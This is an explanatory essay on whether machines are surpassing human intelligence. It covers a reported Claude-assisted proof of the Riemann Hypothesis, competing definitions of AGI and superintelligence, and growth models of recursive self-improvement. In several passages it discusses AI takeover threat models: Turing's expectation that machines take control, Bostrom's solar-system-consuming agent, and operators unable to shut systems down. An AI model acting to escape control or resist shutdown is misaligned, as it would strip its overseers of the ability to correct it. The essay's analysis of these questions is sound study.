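# Is humanity about to lose its place as the most capable intelligence?

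## The question and the words needed to ask it

Cognitive primacy is the position of being the most capable intelligence. Humans have held it so far, but since the middle of the twentieth century mathematicians, statisticians and philosophers have asked whether machines could take it from them. The question became news in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was formal, meaning that it was written in a language, Lean, that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use the language, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

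Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted on 22 November that "super intelligence has arrived" (Mint). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that it "is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that there is still no fully autonomous car, though most teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot that comes close to an eight-year-old (NDTV, 2026, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*). Musk and LeCun could agree on all these facts and still disagree, because Musk was thinking of the hardest thing a machine has done and LeCun of the easy things machines still cannot do. A system that is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others that seem easier has an uneven capability profile, and much of the disagreement is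 about what to call such a system.

### Three questions in one

"Are machines overtaking us?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

Losing our place as the most capable intelligence can mean that machines outperform the best individual humans. This is the easiest version to test, since a person and a machine can be given the same problem. But the result holds only for that problem, and a general "yes" requires deciding how many tasks are enough, and which ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence one that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all of them. As NDTV notes, researchers have no agreed threshold for either. Looser usage is also common. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) describes superintelligence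 as AI with intellect beyond human capability, and on a generous reading, spectacular performance in one field would satisfy that.

It can also mean that machines outperform humanity organised in institutions and equipped with tools. The most capable intelligence on Earth has arguably always been a group of people rather than one person. No one person knows how to build an airliner, but companies can build them because thousands of specialists divide the work, write down what they learn and use instruments that other people made. A machine could beat every individual at every test and still be less capable than people working together in this way.

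The Riemann proof is hard to place in this comparison. It relies on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that a human community wrote. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. One could describe this as a machine outdoing mathematicians or as mathematicians using a very good new tool. If AI always counts as one of humanity's tools, humanity with its tools can never lose, so a useful comparison has to specify which tools each side may use.

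It can also mean that humans hand over decisions. This is a question of authority, which ability alone does not settle. People use pocket calculators that are better than anyone at arithmetic without handing them any decisions. A bank, however, may leave loan decisions to a crude formula because it is cheap, even if that means refusing loans a good loan officer would have granted. Wang treated ability and authority as separate but connected. Giella reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves in every field. Yet Wang also wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", which only makes sense if people still have a choice. So there is a further question of whether humans would lose their place or choose to give it up.

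### How the systems work

The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. The ones in question here are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical formula that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers in the formula that determine these probabilities.

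Training begins with an enormous body of text. The training program shows the model a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then shifts every adjustable number in the model slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone typing them in.

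After this stage, the model continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule marks each attempt, and training makes the better ones more probable. People sometimes give the marks, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often do so by running code against tests or checking a proof in Lean, so developers can produce practice exercises almost without limit. That is one common explanation for models' uneven profiles. It also affects how much to read into the Riemann result. The newsletter Understanding AI considers it possible that the intelligence behind the proof does not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding, and that models may solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding.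 The same article gives equal space to the possibility that the proof is a sign of something close to superintelligence.

Besides size and training, another source of improvement is letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers made significant gains this way in the preceding year.

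An agent is a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task. It works in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, the model writes a command (run this program, open that page), and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next command. Small error rates matter a lot over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices or repairs a mistake, it completes a hundred-step task with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Real agents do repair some of their mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows why a model can be brilliant at single questions and still be unreliable on long tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as increasingly capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors that limit their usefulness in many settings.

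Developers don't write a model's abilities into it, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems with each other and with people. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools during the test and manages what it remembers from one step to the next. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another. "Human level" also needs defining, since it could mean the level of a passer-by with five minutes or of a specialist with a week and a library.

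People can assign AI research to agents. AI R&D automation is the share of the research and engineering behind new AI systems that AI itself carries out. Recursive self-improvement is the loop that may follow, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The still stronger claim of an intelligence explosion is that this loop would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Each can happen without the next. A laboratory might automate nearly all of its programming and still have to wait for experiments to finish. Lichtenberg reports that Wang counted experimentation among the remaining obstacles, even while predicting that the models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research.

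### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than any of this machinery. The British mathematician Alan Turing defended it in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May of that year. He argued that a digital computer could be a brain in all but material. His argument rests on the theory of universal computing machines, which he had already worked out. A computer can imitate any other calculating machine once it is programmed to work out what that machine would print. If a brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

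Turing acknowledged that he was assuming the brain's behaviour is calculable in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. The computer would also need enough speed and storage, and Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine of his day. Nobody knew how to write the programme, though he expected the process to be close to teaching. These are grounds for a possibility and don't imply a date, but Turing still offered two guesses. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell its answers from a man's. He also guessed, much more loosely, that if machines surpassed people at all, they would almost certainly do so within the next millennium. He distinguished being out-thought from losing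 control. Even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a radio discussion programme from Manchester, Turing (1951) went further and said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually to take control.

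The statistician I. J. Good (1965) added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He began from the premise that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, that "singularity" is now a common name for this explosion. Musk used the word to greet the Riemann proof.

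Good argued mostly from logic, and his argument depends heavily on his definition. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is by definition better at designing machines. The deduction does not cover a machine that is better at proofs but worse at, say, judging which experiment is worth running. Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is often left out. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes it, but MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before it, even though the institute is best known for worrying about how to control such machines.

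People had been discussing the idea for half a century when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom used the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His main claim was that if machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, humanity's fate could depend on what the machines did, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, although people would have the advantage of moving first. He supported this with analogies and thought experiments more than with measurements of existing systems. In one thought experiment, recalled by Understanding AI, an AI agent given the task of proving the Riemann Hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The hypothesis has since been proved without any such step, so the proof did not require the vastly greater powers of Bostrom's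 imagined agent. This does not refute Bostrom, because his thought experiment was about an agent that had those powers.

### What a turning point could be

People who say humanity is at a turning point may mean a moment, a period, or a point after which nobody can undo the change. Musk's "has arrived" suggests a moment. Wang's post emphasizes how people act over the next year, which sounds more like a period that ends in something irreversible.

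If machines overtake people at a single moment, they should pass the best people at many unrelated tasks at nearly the same time, and observers who disagree about definitions should still arrive at roughly the same date. If machines pass people at different tasks decades apart, that counts against a single moment. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago but, according to LeCun, have not yet passed them at driving. Even for driving, the date is hard to settle, because LeCun meant driving with no human help anywhere, while a reader quoted by NDTV replied that superhuman self-driving cars already carry customers.

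Under the period reading, we should see just this kind of scatter, with AI overtaking humans in one ability after another and ordinary work changing some time later. Understanding AI describes the Riemann proof as the end of a six-month run of AI results in mathematics, which fits a period better than a single day even within one field. But almost any record fits this reading unless its defenders say how long the period lasts and what would complete it. A long stall that leaves humans ahead in large areas of thought decades from now should count against it, as should AI suddenly overtaking humans everywhere at once, which would favour the moment reading.

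Testing for irreversibility requires different evidence. One would look for people who tried to take back a task or a decision and could not, such as operators unable to shut a system down or organisations that no longer employ anyone who can do the work by hand. Successful reversals would be evidence against irreversibility. After the backlash to his post, Wang argued that the path is not inevitable and, as Lichtenberg reports, pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. This is thin evidence, because it shows that one company could wait but not whether the industry could stop or go back. A point of no return is also hard to recognise at the time, and it need not coincide with machines overtaking people in ability. Institutions could come to depend on machines that are still worse than the best people, or they could remain able to shut down machines that are much better.

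### What there is to go on

The several kinds of evidence do not all address the same question. Definitions and theory can show whether a claim is coherent and what follows from its premises, as Good's argument does, but not whether the premises are true. Tests produce scores, but they nearly always compare machines with individuals on tasks that can be written down and marked, so they provide little evidence about institutions. Solved research problems are harder to dismiss because the model could not have memorised the answers, though news coverage mostly leaves out the failed attempts.

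The most direct evidence of how much AI research AI now does is in the records of AI companies, which choose what to publish and have products to sell. Observing ordinary work can show whether test scores turn into useful output, though usually only some time later. Incidents in which a system does something its operators did not intend are evidence about control. They show that something can happen but give little idea of how often it does. Surveys and forecasts collect the expectations of people who have thought about the subject, who can still be badly wrong about dates. Irving John Good, for example, thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

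## What would make a machine more intelligent than humanity

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Later definitions require less, or something different, so a system can meet one definition but not another. A hypothetical system called the prover will illustrate the differences. It proves theorems no mathematician has managed to prove, but it fails some simple office tasks, such as reconciling two expense sheets, and it doesn't retain what it learns from one session to the next.

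### One score for every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs and programs alike. They condensed the informal definitions experts had given into one idea, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

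Here π is the agent, which is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions (a wider sense of "agent" than an AI model with tools). An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. It could describe a maze, a game or a job. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in one environment, and Σ means adding up the results over all the environments in E. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

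The remaining term, the weight, depends on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a million times less. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

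Nobody can compute the score, because finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. So one can keep finding shorter descriptions without ever being sure of having the shortest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score as a concept, not a measurement, to explain what progress in AI means.

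Some rankings can still be worked out. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, and lower than a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. That program gains a little almost everywhere, while Deep Blue gains only at chess. A proof checker is a fairly short program, but a program describing an office, with its staff, files and unwritten customs, would be enormously longer. Failing at office work would therefore barely lower the prover's score, which is probably not what most people want from a definition of intelligence. Forgetting could lower it more. Legg and Hutter also show that an agent that keeps track of more of its history can exploit patterns that a more forgetful one misses. Nobody can calculate whether the prover outscores a person.

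*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Another concern is that K depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable choices. But K is in an exponent, so a 20-bit shift in one environment and not in another changes their relative weight by a factor of about a million. Two people using different languages could therefore rank the same two agents differently, even though the scale was supposed to be absolute.

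### Learning instead of skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also objects to the absolute scale, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He thinks a measure of intelligence must state the range of tasks it covers, and that we can sensibly assess only the range that matters to humans.

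François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what a system started with, how much practice it had, and how much the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Chollet defines it this way because developers can use enough training data or hand-written knowledge to make a program excellent at a task without making it any better at handling something new.

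In Chollet's formal version, an intelligent system produces "skill programs", each of which is a fixed ability to do some task. In one of his examples, a training algorithm for games is the intelligent system, and the finished network it outputs is a skill program. Read strictly, this makes the prover a skill program, because it no longer changes, and the intelligence would belong to the process that trained it. A defender of the prover could reply that it works out new problems within a session, and that this is learning too. Its intelligence would then depend on how little practice it needs. Either way, the theorems alone don't show how intelligent the prover is, since a mathematician needs only a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model.

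In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right. A machine that could out-think everyone would be more capable than humanity, even if it had learned slowly and at huge expense. Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficient learning, wanted a definition that would be useful for building tests, and he does not claim it is the one true definition.

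### Measured against people

The other main definitions use human performance as the standard. Bostrom's requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. The prover is not superintelligent by this definition, because office work is surely a domain of interest. It is unclear how many failures "virtually" allows.

Bostrom also distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. Each kind is good at different things, but Bostrom thought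 any of them could eventually build the others.

The collective form is the most relevant to whether a machine could surpass humanity. A machine would have to outperform companies and scientific fields, which are already collections of smaller intellects. A large population of AI copies might do this even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. But adding copies helps only when a task can be divided into parts. According to the reading group's guide, ten people looking for one fact online will find it only a bit sooner than one person, whereas someone working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time.

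A critic of Bostrom's book argues in the 2016 blog post *machine learning futures 6* that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another to plan together. If so, it is hard to separate a person's intelligence from the group's, and comparing a single human with a machine leaves out much of what made the human capable.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems instead of setting a single threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the scheme. The grades above "Emerging" are "Competent" (matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (outperforming all humans). The scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones, which have to reach their grade across most tasks. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program,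 is a narrow Virtuoso. On this account, the general systems of about 2024 had only reached Emerging.

The prover is a narrow Virtuoso or better at theorems, but its general grade is harder to determine. If it fails only a few office tasks, those failures might hardly matter, because the general grade depends on "most tasks". But the version of the scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) expects a general system to learn new skills. On a strict reading, a system that forgets everything overnight is not general at all. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the choice between narrow and general is too crude. They suggest five degrees of generality, which would place the prover somewhere in between.

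Even the top grade compares a system with humans taken one at a time, so it leaves the question about humanity open.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and made it much more specific. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test results. From it they took ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score:

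| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

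A score of 100% would mean AGI. The prover can reach 90% at most, because it retains nothing and so scores zero for long-term memory storage. Its theorems hardly raise its score, because the test covers the mathematics an educated adult can do, from arithmetic to calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would add no points there. This is reasonable in a definition of human-level AI, but the score can't be used to identify a machine that goes far beyond people.

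*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that the systems in the 2025 study do not match a well-educated adult, because the definition requires them to do so across the whole profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes existing measures in general as covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

### Why the scores don't add up to a ranking

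The prover keeps getting mixed verdicts because, under most of these definitions, intelligence is a list of abilities rather than a single quantity. Suppose we score each contender on every ability. If A scores at least as high as B on all of them and higher on some, we can rank A above B. If each scores higher than the other on some abilities, the scores alone don't rank them. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it ranks only some pairs.

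To rank such a pair anyway, someone has to choose weights. Suppose the prover scores 100 on theorems and 40 on office tasks, while a person scores 60 and 80. With equal weights both average 70, although anyone who needed a theorem proved or an expense report done would clearly prefer one over the other. The machine becomes "more intelligent" if theorems get slightly more than half the weight, and the person does if they get slightly less, even though neither one's abilities have changed.

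An average can also hide how much one weakness can limit a system's other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates model scores under a range of averaging rules, some of which lower the score much more for weak spots, and the scores change with the rule.

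GPT-5's scores show how much the choice of average can matter. The ordinary average of its ten abilities is 57%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. If that score rose to 10%, the ordinary average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%. The improvement could be trivial or the most important one available, depending on which average one uses.

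Another option is not to average scores across different kinds of task. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) keeps a separate score for each family of tasks, counts the worst result within each family, and awards a level only to systems that pass a threshold in every family. Under that rule, a theorem prover stays at a low level however good its proofs are. But the rule is too harsh in other cases. If hearing were one of the families, a deaf mathematician would fail. Legg and Hutter recount a related worry of the psychologist David Wechsler, who thought early human intelligence tests relied so much on verbal skills that they put deaf people at a disadvantage.

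Comparison is still possible. Humans don't beat other animals at everything either. Rats learn some kinds of relationship much more easily through smell than through their other senses, and they would do well on a test built around that. But hardly anyone doubts that humans and rats can be ranked, because nearly any weighting of abilities that people would accept puts humans ahead. Similarly, "machines are more intelligent than people" could be a solid claim even if machines still failed at a few things, as long as they came out ahead under nearly every reasonable weighting. The prover doesn't meet that standard when compared with an ordinary office worker.

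The standard is higher when a machine is compared with humanity as a whole. Humanity is at least as good as the best specialist in each skill, and some tasks, such as building an airliner, require an organisation.

### Whether intelligence is the right thing to compare

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) describes asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference why solving problems faster should make a system superhuman if it cannot consciously reflect on itself, feel for others or tell right from wrong. She accepts that machines can have superhuman speed or accuracy, but objects to concluding that they are therefore superhuman, or more than human. She argues that this way of talking devalues human agency and hides the things about being human that we care about. She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in critical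 infrastructure is dangerous, and thinks one can make that case without the word "superhuman".

Lengthening the list can meet part of her objection. Empathy and moral judgement show up in what people do, for example when they advise a friend or settle a dispute, and a test could include such tasks. *Superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, quotes a 1997 definition by Bostrom that explicitly required "general wisdom and social skills". A fast problem-solver without them would not have qualified. Newer measures tend to neglect these abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count cognitive empathy under common sense, which is worth 2% of the total, and theory of mind as one part of on-the-spot reasoning.

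The rest of Vallor's objection is that AI tools have no inner life, which no list of tasks will capture. The best reply is that cognitive primacy is a claim about capability. A machine that felt nothing could still find better proofs and plans than people do, and the consequences for people would be much the same. This reply doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. It does concede to Vallor that being outperformed wouldn't show that humans matter less, and her complaint is fair against anyone who infers that it would.

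Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that intelligence is the wrong property to compare. In their view, AI's effects on the world depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. History supports this well. People today are born with much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they have vastly more power because of accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. If AI is one more tool, it may increase human power even while it outperforms individual humans on many tests.

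Bostrom (2009) made the counterargument years earlier in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and argues that those brains made social organisation and technology possible. If intelligence produces power over the long run, a rival intelligence deserves attention before it has any power, because by the time that power is visible it may be too late to respond.

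Both arguments can be right, but about different comparisons. A difference in brains plausibly explains most of the difference in power between species, but very little of the difference between ancient and modern humans. The real disagreement is over which of these cases AI resembles, and that depends partly on whether AI systems stay tools. Power is not much easier to measure than intelligence. If a company uses a model to design a drug, anyone measuring power has to decide whether to attribute it to the model, the company or both. Neither intelligence nor power guarantees the other. A brilliant system that nobody connects to anything has little power, while a crude loan formula that a bank relies on has some, so the question of control needs its own evidence.

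### How the words loosened in 2026

"AGI" has never had a single meaning. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a range of definitions. The psychologist Gary Marcus asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another definition requires a system to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which most people would call superintelligence.

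Companies have also used commercial criteria. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered setting the threshold at $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has also earned billions.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the AGI era had begun with its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was predicting a future consensus, which no measurement made in September could refute. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose puzzles test how efficiently systems learn something new, described Astra as meaningful progress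 but declined to call it AGI.

The same month, "superintelligence" also became an official name for AI in general. An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It leaves earlier regulations and contracts as they are. The White House lists the order on its website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text.

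The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it sets no new threshold of ability. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people set, so a program that recommends films would qualify. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of current systems.

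The order's stated reason is that federal terminology should reflect what the technology can now do. A week earlier, Trump had argued in a speech at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

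Musk welcomed the new name in early October. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*, a Russian news report, says he declared that there would be no more "AI" and that "super intelligence" was better. Seven weeks later he greeted the Riemann proof with the words "super intelligence has arrived". The occasion suggests he meant something stronger than software in general, but by then the phrase could mean either.

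## The theory of self-accelerating AI progress and the case against it

A machine that meets no definition of superintelligence today might still be on its way to meeting one. People who expect machines to far surpass humans quickly usually argue that AI research is itself intellectual work, so a good enough AI could do it and speed up its own improvement.

This was essentially Good's argument, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good tacitly assumed the process repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second a third, and so on. But a machine that can design a better one might need ten years to make a 1% improvement, and its successor might manage only half as much. Good's premises allow this, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

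### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps in 2010. His premises are that there will be AI (a machine of at least human-level intelligence), that AI will lead to AI+ (one more intelligent than the most intelligent human), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

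The first step fails if nobody can build a machine with human-level general intelligence. Chalmers argued that evolution produced such intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. One could object that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and perhaps a lot of luck, or that the brain does something no computer can.

The second step requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can keep improving once it works. Copying a human brain exactly would produce human-level AI without showing anyone how to build something better. Training AI to imitate human writing might have a similar problem, since the best examples are only about as good as the best writers. Reinforcement learning avoids this wherever a computer can check the answers, as it can for a formal proof. It is less clear what would replace human examples in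 fields where only people can judge the results and judging them is slow.

The third step assumes proportionality: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as at the start, and the process leads to AI++. But if the gains halve each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, so the process doesn't lead to AI++ even though each generation still builds a better one.

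Chalmers defended proportionality with the example of Turing, who was intelligent enough to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence about later generations of AI, because Turing worked in a field that hardly anyone had explored. Intelligence also has no agreed scale, so it is unclear what "10% more intelligent" means.

### A growth model

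Recent work avoids the problem of units by borrowing a model from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for software capability, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of computers can do. If A doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers. Let E stand for all the research effort anyone has put into the software so far. The model assumes that

A = E<sup>r</sup>

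where r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. As long as people do the research, effort per month depends on how many of them the companies hire. Once AI does all of it, effort per month is proportional to A, and this closes the loop.

To double A, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new effort as the one before. Meanwhile the automated workforce has doubled, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes relative to the one before:

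2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1−r)/r</sup>

Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because this factor is then below 1, and slows down when r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Effort, relative to previous doubling | Time, relative to previous doubling | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 3.0, 4.0, 5.4, 7.3, 9.8 |
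| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 3.0, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1, 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 3.0, 1.9, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 |

With r = 1.2, the doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.891), or about 27 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software capability becomes infinite at that point. Most of the growth comes right at the end. After 25 months, software capability has doubled 22 times, to about four million times its starting level, and the next doubling takes a week.

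Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the equation's prediction of infinity. Exponential growth describes the start of many processes that later level off, and accelerating growth could likewise be a good description for a while. The equation doesn't show how long the acceleration would last, which matters a great deal.

An explosion is also compatible with diminishing returns. When r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more effort than the last because ideas get harder to find. Progress still accelerates, since the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

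### How large is r?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson popularised this framing in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They estimated r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, from the years when people did the research. If efficiency doubles every 12 months and cumulative effort doubles every 18, r is 1.5.

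Eth and Davidson's best data came from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI had compared the fall in computing power needed to train a system with the growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning Atari-style games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. They advised being especially cautious about that last figure.

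They then adjusted the numbers by judgement. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they leave out new abilities, measuring only reductions in the computing power needed for existing ones. Each omission might double r, so their best guess became roughly 1 to 4. But all this progress happened while computing power was growing fast, and an explosion driven purely by software would not have that growth. To allow for this, they lowered their guess to about 0.5 to 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, each takes about 30% less time. The data point towards acceleration, but the adjustments are as large as the differences between the estimates, and there was no published estimate for language models, the kind of software that matters most here.

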